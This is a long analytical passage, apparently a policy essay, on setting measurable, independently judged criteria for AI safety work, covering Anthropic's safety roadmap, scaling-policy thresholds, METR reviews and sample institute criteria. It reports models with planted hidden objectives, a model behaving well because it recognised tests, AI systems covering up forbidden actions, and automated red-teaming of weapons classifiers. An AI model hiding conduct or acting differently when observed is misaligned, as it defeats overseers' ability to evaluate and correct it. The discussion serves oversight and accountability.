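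Planting problems in models deliberately would supply that number. Anthropic had already published a small experiment like this in March 2025, in which one group trained a model to have a hidden objective and four teams tried to find it. Three teams succeeded. They could look inside the model and search its training data, while the fourth could do neither, so the result can't be attributed to interpretability alone. One model is also too small a sample to establish "most".

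A larger version might use 40 models with a planted problem and 40 without. To pass, teams would have to find at least 32 of the problems and wrongly flag no more than four of the clean models. Other teams would try the same task using only the models' written output. If the first teams found 32 problems and the others found 28, the tools for looking inside the models would have added only four, and Anthropic would have to decide whether that justified their cost.

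Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability researchers used to focus on fully understanding models by taking them apart into components, but over the past year have moved towards work that should help with safety now or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve harder problems without writing down their reasoning, so reading what they write may reveal less. Another is that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and researchers need to find out why.

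Lindsey reports a change of priorities rather than a missed goal, which seems fair, since Amodei's aim was to detect problems and the team has shifted its focus from one route to that aim to more direct ones. But Lindsey also writes that the new monitoring tools are not yet reliable enough to be a main line of defence, so it is hard to see how Anthropic could meet a strict reading of the goal by 1 January. It could still meet the goal by the end of the year if it decides what the goal means. Anthropic's published safety roadmap gives more precise dates for some of its interpretability work, although the company retired the relevant goal in October, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026).

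### Google DeepMind's measurable tasks

Google DeepMind's team made a similar move a year earlier. In December 2025, Smith and seven colleagues wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving problems directly and measuring its progress with experiments. The team's leader explained why in a talk the next day.

Nanda writes in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that his team spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which try to separate a model's internal activity into recognisable concepts. At first the researchers measured how well the separated concepts could reconstruct the original activity. They could improve that score, but Nanda doubts he learned much in the six months spent on it. Then they tried the technique on particular jobs. It was good at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of, but much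 simpler methods were better at detecting a concept the researchers already had in mind. The reconstruction score was a proxy, and they didn't know what it stood for until they ran these tests.

Nanda's example of useful work comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in one set of tests, because it could tell they were tests. Researchers compared the model's internal activity on prompts about being tested with its activity on prompts about talking to a real user. When they subtracted the difference, the model seemed to stop treating the tests as tests, and they could try again to measure its behaviour. They did this without anything close to a complete understanding of the model.

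Nanda now starts with a long-term goal, such as making future models believe they are not being tested, and looks for a task on today's models that tracks progress toward it. Researchers can also follow their curiosity, but the team tries to check after two weeks whether they have found something true and useful. If they haven't, they change their approach or move on.

DeepMind's older aim doesn't seem to have had a deadline to miss. Even so, Nanda is blunter about the old approach than most organisations are about their failures. The two-week limit is a good habit, but the team chooses its own tasks and judges its own results. Outsiders mostly see the projects that survived, so they can't tell whether the team drops one idea in ten or nine in ten.

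### Can anyone schedule research?

Many researchers would say that changes like these are normal, because nobody can predict when a discovery will come. Dalrymple expected his theorists to switch problems as often as every month. A four-year deadline may also lead a team to pick problems it already knows how to solve, or to call a weak result a solution. And a plan can go out of date because of outside events, as ARIA's did when general AI models improved.

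This is a good argument against judging researchers by whether they made a discovery on time. But funders still have to make decisions on a schedule, such as when they renew a grant or divide up chips. A stop-or-continue point sets in advance the date of such a decision, the test that will inform it, and what will happen after each result. Outsiders can then judge whether the funder ran the test and followed its own rule, even if the research fails.

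An example with invented numbers shows why it is better to judge the rule than the outcome of each project. Suppose an agency funds 100 projects that each cost £6 million a year for three years, and 20 of them would eventually work. Without any checks, it spends £1.8 billion, or £90 million per success. If it adds a test after the first year that 90 per cent of the future successes and 30 per cent of the future failures pass, it continues with 42 projects, spends about £1.1 billion in total, and gets 18 successes at about £61 million each. The test also stops two projects that would have worked, but finding them ten years later would not be evidence that the rule was wrong.

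The averages are less reassuring for a company with one team working on one problem. If OpenAI had applied this test to Superalignment, it would have had a one in ten chance of stopping work that was going to succeed, with no other projects to make up for the loss. If an effort like that fails its midterm test, the company should probably change the method or the leaders instead of closing it.

DARPA has asked for such tests for decades. George Heilmeier, its director in the mid-1970s, left a list of questions for anyone proposing a research programme: what the researchers are trying to do, how it is done today, what is new about the approach and why it might work, who cares, what the risks are, what it will cost, and how long it will take. The last question is which "mid-term and final 'exams'" will be used to check for success.

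OpenAI roughly answered most of these questions in 2023. It had a problem that people cared about, a new approach, a share of computing power and a four-year deadline. It also planned to train misaligned models on purpose to see whether its methods would detect them, and it could have used such models for a public test halfway through, in July 2025. Outsiders would have planted hidden objectives in 20 models, and OpenAI would have continued if the team found at least 15, or published the result and changed its approach if it found fewer. The original team had been gone for 14 months by then, so a publicly scheduled test would have required OpenAI to explain who was going to take it.

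ARIA planned a demonstration that would serve as a final test. The boundary between the programme's two phases could have served as an interim test if ARIA had written down the criteria for passing. ARIA may do better next time, since Kathleen Fisher, who created HACMS at DARPA, became its chief executive in February 2026.

Heilmeier's last question is harder to answer for AI than for most technologies. Someone writing an exam in 2023 could easily have overlooked the possibility that a model would behave well because it could tell it was being tested. An agency can deal with this by setting the date, the judge and the consequences at the start, and letting the judge choose the exact tasks a month before the exam.

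## Anthropic's published safety goals and their outcomes

Since February 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published a list of safety goals with target dates. When it finishes, changes or drops a goal, it keeps the old wording in a public archive, so outsiders can compare what the company planned with what it says it did. Anthropic has done more than OpenAI, which doesn't appear to have arranged any report on its 2027 deadline, and ARIA, which hasn't promised to score the aims it replaced. But Anthropic decides for itself whether it has met each goal, and some of its judgments are generous.

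### The Frontier Safety Roadmap

Anthropic publishes its safety goals in a list called the Frontier Safety Roadmap. The goals cover security (preventing theft of its models or tampering with them), safeguards against dangerous use, alignment (making sure the models don't cause harm on their own), and policy. Anthropic makes the list public because a public deadline is a "forcing function" that gets departments to work together, and because it hopes other developers will publish their own goals. It also promises to report whether it achieves each goal.

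The table lists the dated goals so far, taken from the 19 October roadmap and Anthropic's archive, *Previous goals*. Anthropic itself judges whether each goal has been met. Three of the open goals probably date from February, since the company's change log doesn't list them as later additions.

| Goal | Set in 2026 | Due | Test of success | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report on data retention | 19 February | 1 April 2026 | Finish an internal report, then set a new goal within six weeks or announce that there won't be one | Met on 29 March; no new goal |
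| Launch "moonshot" security projects | 19 February | 1 April 2026 | Start one to three projects and set goals for each | Declared met on 2 April |
| Proposals for policymakers | 19 February | 1 July 2026 | Develop and share "ambitious" proposals | Declared met on 8 July |
| Moonshot: extreme security, phase 1 | 2 April | 15 May, later 30 September 2026 | List the components needed, with a first analysis of costs and timing | "Broadly achieved" |
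| Moonshot: provable inference | 2 April | 30 September 2026 | Build a prototype that proves which model produced an output | "Broadly achieved" |
| Upholding Claude's Constitution | 19 February | 1 October 2026 | Keep the document current, check training data against it, and test both the models and the company's safety arguments | Retired on 19 October, partly unmet |
| Internal red-teaming | 19 February | 1 January 2027 | Find more substantial flaws than outside bounty hunters do | Declared met on 6 October |
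| Proposal on outside evaluators | 19 October | 15 December 2026 | Publish it | Open |
| Automated investigation of attacks | Probably 19 February | 1 January 2027 | Build a system that investigates misuse with little or no human help | Open |
| "Eyes on everything" | Probably 19 February | 1 January 2027 | Keep central records of all critical AI development, and use AI to search them for threats | Open |
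| Framework on the pace of AI | 19 October | 15 January 2027 | Publish a proposal or explain why not | Open |
| General security improvements | Probably 19 February | 1 July 2027 | Complete "a strong majority" of a list | Open, with two areas added in October |

Some of these tests are easy to apply. For example, anyone will be able to see on 16 December whether the proposal on evaluators is out. Other tests use vague wording. If the security list has 30 items, "a strong majority" could mean 18 or 27. Anthropic has also redacted parts of the public roadmap, and only its full-time employees, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent oversight body, see the full version.

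Anthropic also stated how confident it was in some goals. It had "moderate confidence" in the red-teaming goal, which it says it met almost three months early. It had "high confidence" in the parts of the Constitution goal that didn't depend on interpretability, and one of those parts fell short. Two results are too few to show that the company forecasts its own work poorly. If Anthropic gave probabilities instead of words, outsiders could calculate a Brier score once there were enough goals. If "high" means 90 per cent and "moderate" means 60, the Constitution forecast scores 0.81 and the red-teaming forecast scores 0.16.

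### The red-teaming goal in full

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before someone else does. Anthropic uses filters called classifiers to stop its models from helping people make chemical or biological weapons, and it runs a bug bounty that pays outsiders who find ways past the filters. In February it set out to build an internal red-teaming method that would match or exceed the collective abilities of the bounty's hundreds of participants. It planned to judge its success in a report on whether its own findings were "more substantial in aggregate" than those from the bounty.

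Anthropic built an automated system and compared it with bounties that ran between 20 April and 11 September 2026. Across eight questions and three generations of classifiers, the system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 question-classifier pairs and equalled it in the other. The system took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks to months.

This is a strong result. The 24 pairs aren't independent, because the same eight questions appear three times, but even if each question counts only once, the system did better on all eight. A system exactly as good as the best humans would do that about once in 256 attempts.

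The result doesn't quite match the goal, however. The February wording covered chemical and biological weapons, while the comparison covered only the biological classifiers. The goal was also to match what all the participants could do together, but the published figures compare the system with the best single submission. Suppose that on one question 30 people each find a different minor flaw and the system finds one serious flaw. The system wins that comparison, although the participants have found 30 flaws that need fixing. Anthropic may have considered this, since it judged its findings more substantial in aggregate. It plans to publish a longer account.

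Anthropic alone judged the outcome. It could have asked three outside specialists to rank the human and automated findings without labels showing which were which. The specialists would probably have reached the same verdict on the biological classifiers, given the margin, and they might have asked about the chemical classifiers.

The goal also covers only finding flaws, and finding them faster makes the models safer only if the company fixes them. A natural next goal would set a target for the share of flaws found by the system that can no longer be exploited after 30 days. Anthropic originally set the goal to stay ahead of attackers with the resources of a state. Bounty participants are a reasonable proxy for those attackers, but they are probably weaker.

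### Goals that Anthropic changed

On 5 May, ten days before the first phase of the extreme security project was due, Anthropic moved the deadline to 30 September. It wanted the staff to work on general security improvements, which it thought would do more for safety. It also doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototype environments and planned to put some systems into isolated ones "in the near future", so the project seems to have changed the company's mind about feasibility. It had not concentrated on physical security, although the original plan included it.

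The log also shows why a dated record is useful. In July Anthropic corrected the deadline in the main text from 15 to 30 September and called the earlier date a typing error. An outsider can confirm this explanation because Anthropic's roadmap of 5 May gives 15 September in the list of goals but 30 September in the log of changes. Without that record, the correction would look like a two-week extension.

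A change to the Constitution goal had more effect. Claude's Constitution sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave, and the company had promised to update the public copy within 90 days of "relevant internal updates". In July it changed the goal so that the 90 days start when it deploys a model trained on the new text. If Anthropic revised the document on 1 March and deployed a model trained on it on 1 July, the old wording would require publication by 30 May and the new wording by 29 September. Anthropic described the change as clarifying the language. The new rule is reasonable, because a draft that no deployed model was trained on matters less to the public, but it is easier to meet.

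Anthropic retired the whole goal on 19 October, 18 days after it was due. It reported that it had kept the document current and that interpretability evidence now appears in all recent system cards, the documents it publishes about new models. It also said it had tested its safety arguments with deliberately misaligned models, though "not as extensively as we had intended". It said it had tried a separate check of training data but stopped running it routinely because the check found nothing that existing reviews had missed.

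That last result could mean that the training data is fine or that the check can't find problems. Anthropic could find out which by planting 50 examples that violate the Constitution and counting how many each process catches, much as BioWatch staff spike their filters.

Anthropic deserves credit for admitting the shortfall, but calling the goal "retired" understates the fact that the company partly missed it. Alignment now has no dated goal of its own, apart from the 90-day rule. The roadmap still lists "systematic alignment audits" among the things Anthropic expects to have in place by the time AI can automate research, which it thinks could happen as soon as early 2027.

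Anthropic finished the report for its data retention goal three days early, then decided against setting a dated goal for the work that followed, reasoning that other internal processes would keep staff on schedule. Those processes may be enough for that, but unlike a public date, they can't let outsiders see whether the work is late.

Anthropic counts six of the seven closed goals as complete. A judge who held it to the exact wording and original dates could be sure of only one, the data retention report, which outsiders can't read. Five is probably a fair count, with the first phase of the security project as a late success and the Constitution goal as a partial miss. An outside judge and tighter wording would narrow the range of possible verdicts, which now runs from one to six.

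In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi complains that the roadmap contains "public goals" and no commitments. Anthropic says the goals may change, but that it will "strive to avoid" weakening them simply because it can't carry them out. Outsiders can't check that promise, because the company supplies the reason for each change. The archive still makes it difficult to change the goals quietly. It also shows changes that made the goals more demanding. In October, Anthropic added the physical security of data centres and the security of its computing platforms to its list of improvements.

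### Moving risk thresholds

Unlike the roadmap, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model becomes dangerous enough to need stronger precautions. Raising a threshold lets a company delay those precautions, which is different from loosening a goal to claim more success.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dates from September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, early versions committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic rewrote the policy as version 3.0 in February 2026, and by July it had reached version 3.4. Since version 3.1, the text has made clear that Anthropic can pause even where the policy doesn't require it, as any company can.

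Anthropic keeps every version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from 1.0 to 3.3, on one page, and usually adds a marked-up copy for smaller revisions. The page includes an October 2024 review that lists where the company had not followed its own rules. One round of tests, required every three months, was three days late. Version 2.0 then doubled the interval to six months, on the grounds that rushed tests are worse. The delay did no harm and the reason makes sense, but without the review, few people would know that the company relaxed a limit after missing it.

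The threshold for AI research has changed several times. In March 2025 Anthropic split it into a lower level, fully automating entry-level research work, and a higher level, dramatically speeding up AI progress. In February 2026 it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower level, but wrote that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it liked. Because nobody could measure the threshold well, Anthropic sensibly wrote a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway.

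The test in version 3.0 was instead whether AI could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean either doubling the overall rate of progress or doubling researchers' productivity. In version 3.1, Anthropic chose the overall rate and said this didn't significantly change the policy.

The two readings can give very different results. Suppose half of all progress comes from research and the other half from more computing power. If AI makes researchers twice as productive, progress speeds up by only 50 per cent (0.5 + 2 × 0.5 = 1.5). Researchers would need to become three times as productive to double it. A model could therefore cross the threshold on the productivity reading well before crossing it on the one Anthropic chose. The company would also have to estimate how fast progress would have been without AI, which nobody can observe.

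In May, version 3.3 revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons to "better track the threat model of concern". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has sections on the changes to both thresholds. When a threshold changes, the company could also report whether its latest model would have crossed the old one. If the result is the same under both, critics have little reason to object to the change.

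METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, examined Anthropic's claims about the models the company had on 15 July. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe was low but disagrees with Anthropic about the research threshold, finding it plausible that the models had already crossed this early-warning threshold. The review came out on 5 November, 16 weeks later. That is a long delay for an early warning, especially as Anthropic thinks research could be fully automated within months.

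"Plausible" also leaves it unclear whether the threshold has been crossed. A better rule would treat the threshold as crossed whenever the company or its reviewer can't rule out that it has been. This would lead to some unnecessary precautions, a tradeoff people also accept with smoke alarms.

### What METR could check

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. In February, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concludes that the company's case did not adequately support this claim, which could still be true. In May, METR (2026) published both its original review and an updated one that anticipated changes to Anthropic's public report, with an appendix explaining how the two reviews differed.

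The August report also assessed the risk that the company's models might act against people's wishes in high-stakes work. It included Claude's review of that assessment, which may catch mistakes but can't count as an outside check.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined the same assessment for METR in October. The reviewers called their work "relatively lightweight" and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. That is reassuring about this review, but the power to veto can also affect which reviews get written.

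The terms for independent evaluators have since improved. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was getting access similar to that of employees and would publish its results. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture. It says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess.

For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR saw a great deal of private evidence about how much AI was speeding up the company's research, and it could freely publish its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know its conclusions and roughly what is missing, but they can't check the reasoning. This matters more than usual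 because METR thought much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

People therefore have to trust METR, but Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that they shouldn't. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a research centre that also hosts lab staff. Gyges points out that an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit, and adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

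The complaint about authority is right. Under the October terms, Anthropic could have blocked a review, and in November it could still redact one. The complaint about independence fits less well with METR's record, since METR publicly told Anthropic that one report didn't support its conclusion and that a threshold might already have been crossed. Gyges wrote in September, before METR made the second statement. An honest reviewer can still share too many of the company's assumptions, so a second reviewer from outside METR's social circle would be worth having.

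So far METR has judged Anthropic's claims about risk but not its roadmap, which Anthropic has judged itself. Anthropic could change that for the two goals due on 1 January by giving METR a written test for each before then, such as requiring a system to find at least 16 of 20 staged attacks without human help. METR could run the tests and publish a one-word result for each without revealing how the system works.

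### The Public Benefit Report

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which means it must balance its shareholders' interests with the public's. Its *Public Benefit Report* (2026) is the first of a planned annual series on how the company defines success and what progress it has made. The report sets out five aims. The table paraphrases the definitions on the accompanying web page, which has the same title.

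| Aim | Definition of success | What a judge would have to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Solve the technical problems of AI safety | Companies can develop and deploy powerful AI without severe, irreversible harm | How many years without such harm would be enough |
| Make safety a universal practice backed by law | Developers everywhere follow safe practices, with norms to sustain them and regulation to enforce them | Which practices are safe, and whether one careless developer means failure |
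| Strengthen democracy and stability | Democracies lead in AI and use it to serve the public and promote peace | How to measure the lead, and which countries count as democracies |
| Expand prosperity | AI brings unprecedented growth, which lets every person pursue a good life | What growth rate is high enough, and how to tell whether AI caused it |
| Share the benefits | Transformative benefits and new opportunities reach people everywhere | How large a benefit must be, and how many people must receive it |

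Like the outcomes in the British cyber strategy, these definitions describe a good world without giving a threshold or a date, and meeting most of them depends on far more than one company. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, acknowledges in the foreword that in some areas the company can succeed only with others. A checkable version would have to separate Anthropic's contribution from the state of the world. For the second aim, the company could count how many of the ten largest developers let outsiders test their models before release, then ask those developers whether Anthropic's example had influenced them.

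Her evidence is more concrete than the definitions. The World Health Organization's Africa office now uses Claude to write its situation report on an Ebola outbreak in under an hour, when it used to take up to a day. This example includes a baseline and a later figure, but the benefit depends on whether anyone acts sooner because the report is faster. In Burkina Faso, dashboards that Claude built from clinic registers showed that more than 6,000 women had come for prenatal care but only 1,762 had given birth with a health worker present. The gap may indicate a problem, which the team is still investigating.

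Amodei also reports that defenders used Claude to find more than 33,000 serious security flaws in widely used software, but this number means little without knowing how many of the flaws people fixed. It could become a useful baseline if next year's report gave both figures. Most of her other examples are about the benefits of AI, so they are weak evidence of progress on the first and hardest aim.

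The report closes with a commentary from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose job is to hold Anthropic to its mission. Anthropic (2026) says the trustees own no shares in the company and are independent of its managers and investors. Since April the Trust has been able to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports, and it must approve the reviewers. It also sees the unredacted roadmap. The Trust would therefore be a better judge of the goals than Anthropic's managers, and it could start by confirming or disputing each "completed" label in the archive.

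ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), an Associated Press report on Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public, cites outside experts who are uneasy about how much leeway they think the company has in deciding how to measure its benefit to society. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said the real test will come when public benefit "becomes costly". Anthropic could prepare for that test by committing now to a few measures for the 2027 report, before it knows which of them will be expensive to meet.

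### Auditors by 31 December

Other companies have published fewer goals that outsiders could score this way. OpenAI's best-known dated safety goal is still its Superalignment promise, which is due in July 2027, and Google DeepMind's interpretability team judges its own projects.

In September 2026, Anthropic and other developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due on 31 January 2027.

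Checking whether each company has met the December deadline will be easy, but a company could meet it almost as easily without much effect. OpenAI and Google already have safety teams, and a company could sign a contract on 30 December for a two-week review of documents it has already published. The deadlines are also in an awkward order, because the companies will choose their auditors before the standards exist.

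The White House could fix much of this in the January standards by requiring each company to name its auditor, disclose what it pays them, and publish what the auditor may see and whether the company can veto or redact the findings. METR already discloses most of this about its work with Anthropic. If all six companies disclosed as much, outsiders could at least tell a serious audit from a token one before the first results came in.

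## What the cases share, and a worked set of criteria

The table compares ten cases on the seven parts of a checkable criterion, based on each case's main goals. "Partly" means the part was vague or covered only some of the goals. "Itself" means the body, or an organisation it belongs to, judges the body's work.

| Case | Measure | Baseline | Threshold | Date | Judge | Access to data | Rule for revisions |
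|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK cyber programme, 2016–21 | Partly | No | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | No |
| BioWatch | Partly | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| ACE forecasting tournament | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| Global Health Security Index | Partly | Yes | No | No | No | Partly | No |
| UK AI Security Institute | No | No | No | No | Itself | Partly | No |
| US centre (formerly the US AI Safety Institute) | No | No | No | No | No | No | No |
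| EU AI Office | Partly | No | No | Yes | Itself | Yes | No |
| OpenAI's Superalignment | Partly | No | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| ARIA's Safeguarded AI | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Itself | Partly | Partly |
| Anthropic's roadmap | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Itself | Partly | Yes |

The lack of a threshold was the most serious problem. British and American auditors had the authority and access to judge the cyber programme and BioWatch, but they could not say whether either had succeeded because nobody had decided what result would count as success. The seven cases with no threshold also had no rule for revising their goals, but this was rarely the main obstacle because a goal without a number leaves little to revise.

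Governments and companies tend to lack different parts of a checkable criterion. The cyber programme and BioWatch had outside auditors but vague goals and loose deadlines, while OpenAI and Anthropic set dates but appointed no outside judge. ACE had both set dates and an outside judge, probably because its funder, IARPA, was paying five competing teams and wanted a clear verdict on which to drop. A department with a single programme to defend has less reason to want a clear verdict.

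### Why "no catastrophe" fails as a criterion

A decade without an AI catastrophe would be weak evidence that an AI safety institute had succeeded. This is a problem for the obvious criterion, that no catastrophe happens, even though it has a measure and a threshold and anyone can check it.

If catastrophes happen at random at an average rate of r a year, the chance of seeing none in T years is e^(−rT). The highest rate compatible with ten years without a catastrophe, at 95 per cent confidence, is found by solving e^(−10r) = 0.05, which gives r ≈ 0.3 a year, or an average of one catastrophe every three or four years. Lowering that limit to 0.01 a year would take about 300 such years. The calculation also assumes that the risk stays the same, which is hard to believe of AI.

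The criterion is even worse at showing what the institute contributed. Suppose the risk of a catastrophe is 2 per cent a year without the institute and 1 per cent with it. Halving the risk would be a major achievement, but it would only raise the chance of a quiet decade from 82 to 90 per cent. Someone who started with even odds on whether the institute works would, after a quiet decade, be only about 53 per cent confident that it does. And in roughly one case in ten, an institute that had halved the risk would still fail the criterion because a catastrophe happened anyway.

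Small incidents are more common than large ones, so a change in their rate shows up sooner. But they are a good guide to the risk of large ones only if both have the same causes. Better reporting can also make the count rise while the danger falls. It is more practical to measure what the institute can do and what other people do because of it.

### Four sample criteria

The criteria below are for a hypothetical institute that opens in January 2027 and tests frontier models with the developers' consent. All the numbers are illustrative, and a real institute would need to choose its own, preferably after a few months of trial measurements.

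| | Measure | Baseline | Threshold | Date | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Foresight | Average Brier score of 100 published forecasts a year | The score of a simple trend line on the same questions | Better than the trend line every year, and at least 10% better overall | Forecasts for 2027–29; verdict by 31 March 2030 | A university statistics group chosen by the national auditor |
| (b) Detection | Of the serious flaws that an independent team finds, the share that the institute also finds | The share in 2027, say 50% | At least 70%, out of at least 60 flaws | Models tested in 2029; verdict by 31 March 2030 | Outside researchers who match the findings without knowing which team made them |
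| (c) Uptake | The share of recommendations on serious flaws that developers adopt within 180 days, leaving out changes they had already planned | The share in 2027, say 40% | At least 60%, out of at least 40 recommendations | Recommendations sent in 2028; verdict by 30 September 2029 | Outside security researchers with no income from the institute or developers |
| (d) Influence | Of ten government decisions named in advance, the number that the institute's advice probably changed | What officials planned to do before the advice | At least four | Decisions made in 2027–28; verdict by 30 June 2029 | Two former officials and an evaluation specialist, paid by the national auditor |

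The judges would need access to the institute's files for all four criteria, and to developers' records for (c). The institute should get developers to agree to this access when they first agree to testing.

### Foresight

A trend line predicts a number, but the Brier score, the squared gap between a forecast and the result, is calculated from a probability. The judge can use the trend line's past errors to convert its prediction into a probability.

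Suppose the best model's score on a test rose from 40 to 55 per cent last year. A straight line puts it at 70 next December. If the trend line's past errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, it gives a 16 per cent chance of a score above 80. The institute thinks progress is speeding up and says 35 per cent. If the model scores 84, the institute's forecast gets 0.42 and the trend line's gets 0.71, where lower is better. If the model scores 76, the institute's forecast gets 0.12 and the trend line's gets 0.03.

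The institute has to beat the trend line every year because errors in AI forecasts tend to be correlated, so one unexpectedly good model could settle 30 questions in the institute's favour. An institute no better than the trend line would have about a one in eight chance of beating it three years in a row, and the 10 per cent margin makes a lucky pass even less likely. The test is demanding, since there was no evidence in the 2022 forecasting tournament that even the group's median forecast beat a trend line.

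The institute could improve its results by picking questions whose answers it already partly knows, though not by picking easy ones, since the trend line would predict those well too. For example, if it has tested an unreleased model, it can "predict" that model's scores very well. Outsiders should therefore write at least half of the questions, and the judge should report the results for those separately. An institute that missed the target might still be good at testing, but ministers would do better to use the trend line than to ask the institute for forecasts.

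### Detection

Nobody knows how many serious flaws a model has, so an institute can't directly measure what share it has found. Ecologists have the same problem when they count fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them and put them back, then catch a second batch and use the share with marks to estimate the total. Eick and colleagues brought this method to software by treating the defects each inspector finds as one catch, according to *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), a paper on computer-checked mathematics that also uses the method.

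Suppose the institute finds 20 flaws in a model, an independent team finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second team's list serves as a sample of all the flaws in the model. The institute found 10 of the 15 flaws on that list, so its estimated detection rate is 10/15, or 67 per cent. If the institute's 20 flaws are 67 per cent of the total, the total is 20 × 15/10 = 30. The teams found 25 different flaws between them, which leaves about five that neither found. A standard correction for small samples, (20 + 1)(15 + 1)/(10 + 1) − 1, gives a total of 29.5.

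The estimate depends on five assumptions.

| Assumption | How it can fail | Estimated detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Both teams search the same model | The developer fixes the institute's findings before the second team starts | Too low |
| The teams work independently | They use the same tools or swap tips | Too high |
| All flaws are about equally easy to find | Some are obvious and others obscure | Too high |
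| The judge can tell when two findings are the same flaw | The judge counts two wordings of one attack as two flaws | Too low |
| The findings are real | The second team's list includes false alarms | Too low |

The assumption about difficulty is the most worrying. Suppose the model has 60 flaws, 20 easy to find and 40 hard. The institute finds 16 easy ones and four hard ones, and the other team finds 12 easy and three hard. If the teams work independently, about 10 of the flaws they find will be the same, nearly all of them easy. These are the same figures as before, so the estimate is again 30 flaws and a 67 per cent detection rate, but the institute's true rate is 20 out of 60, or 33 per cent.

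Software researchers had this problem long ago. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam write in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* that real projects don't fully meet the method's assumptions, so it underestimates how many flaws are left. They improved the estimate with a correction based on experience. *A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models* lists four versions of the method, which differ in whether they let inspectors vary in skill and flaws vary in how hard they are to find. The calculation above lets the teams vary but assumes that all flaws are equally hard to find. Allowing for both kinds of variation generally takes more than two teams, so a third team may be worth the money.

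*An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) is more pessimistic. It concludes that overlap counts don't work for fuzzing, in which a computer feeds a program huge numbers of odd inputs until something breaks. It often isn't clear whether two crashes come from the same flaw, and the searches aren't independent. AI institutes face both problems when they use automated attacks on models. *A Comprehensive Evaluation* (2001) also found that few studies had compared the method's estimates with the actual number of remaining defects in real software.

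The 67 per cent should therefore be read as a rough upper limit, at least when the teams use similar methods. It is still useful for comparing one year with the next. Planting flaws, as in a staged test, would show how far off the estimate is. Both teams should also work on a frozen copy of the model. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) describes a version of the two-team method for ordinary software, in which one team leaves the flaws it finds unfixed to see whether a second team finds them again. With a frozen copy, the developer can fix the public version straight away.

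The estimate can also guide the work. *Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) presents such estimates as a way to decide whether software needs another inspection. If an estimated five serious flaws remain, the institute can ask the developer for another week.

The criterion requires at least 60 flaws to reduce the uncertainty due to chance. With 10 matches out of 15, the true rate could be from about 42 to 85 per cent, even if every assumption holds. With 40 out of 60, the range narrows to about 54 to 77 per cent. One model probably won't have enough flaws, so the judge would have to combine results from several models.

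Reporting hundreds of trivial flaws wouldn't raise the institute's score, because the score depends on the second team's list. But the institute could raise its score by picking a weak second team that finds only the obvious flaws, so the judge should choose the second team and pay it a bonus for each serious flaw the institute missed.

### Sealed criteria

An institute may not be able to publish even the wording of some criteria. For example, publishing "By 2029 we will be able to detect whether a model can help with step four of making agent X" would reveal to an attacker which step matters. The institute can still fix such criteria in advance without making them public.

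The institute could write the criterion, give it to an auditor with security clearance, and publish a hash of the file. A hash is a short code that anyone with the file can compute. Changing even a comma in the file produces a different code, but the code doesn't reveal the text. The institute should add a line of random characters to the file, because otherwise someone could guess a short text and check the guess against the published hash. On the agreed date, the auditor opens the file, confirms that it matches the hash, examines the evidence, and publishes only "met" or "missed".

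An institute could cheat by sealing ten criteria with thresholds from 10 to 100 per cent and later mentioning only the ones it met. To prevent this, the auditor should publish the number of sealed files at the start and give a verdict on each one. Outsiders also can't tell whether a sealed target was ambitious. No procedure fully solves this, but the auditor could help by asking two cleared scientists to rate the target's difficulty on the day of sealing, and publishing their ratings with the verdict.

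### Uptake

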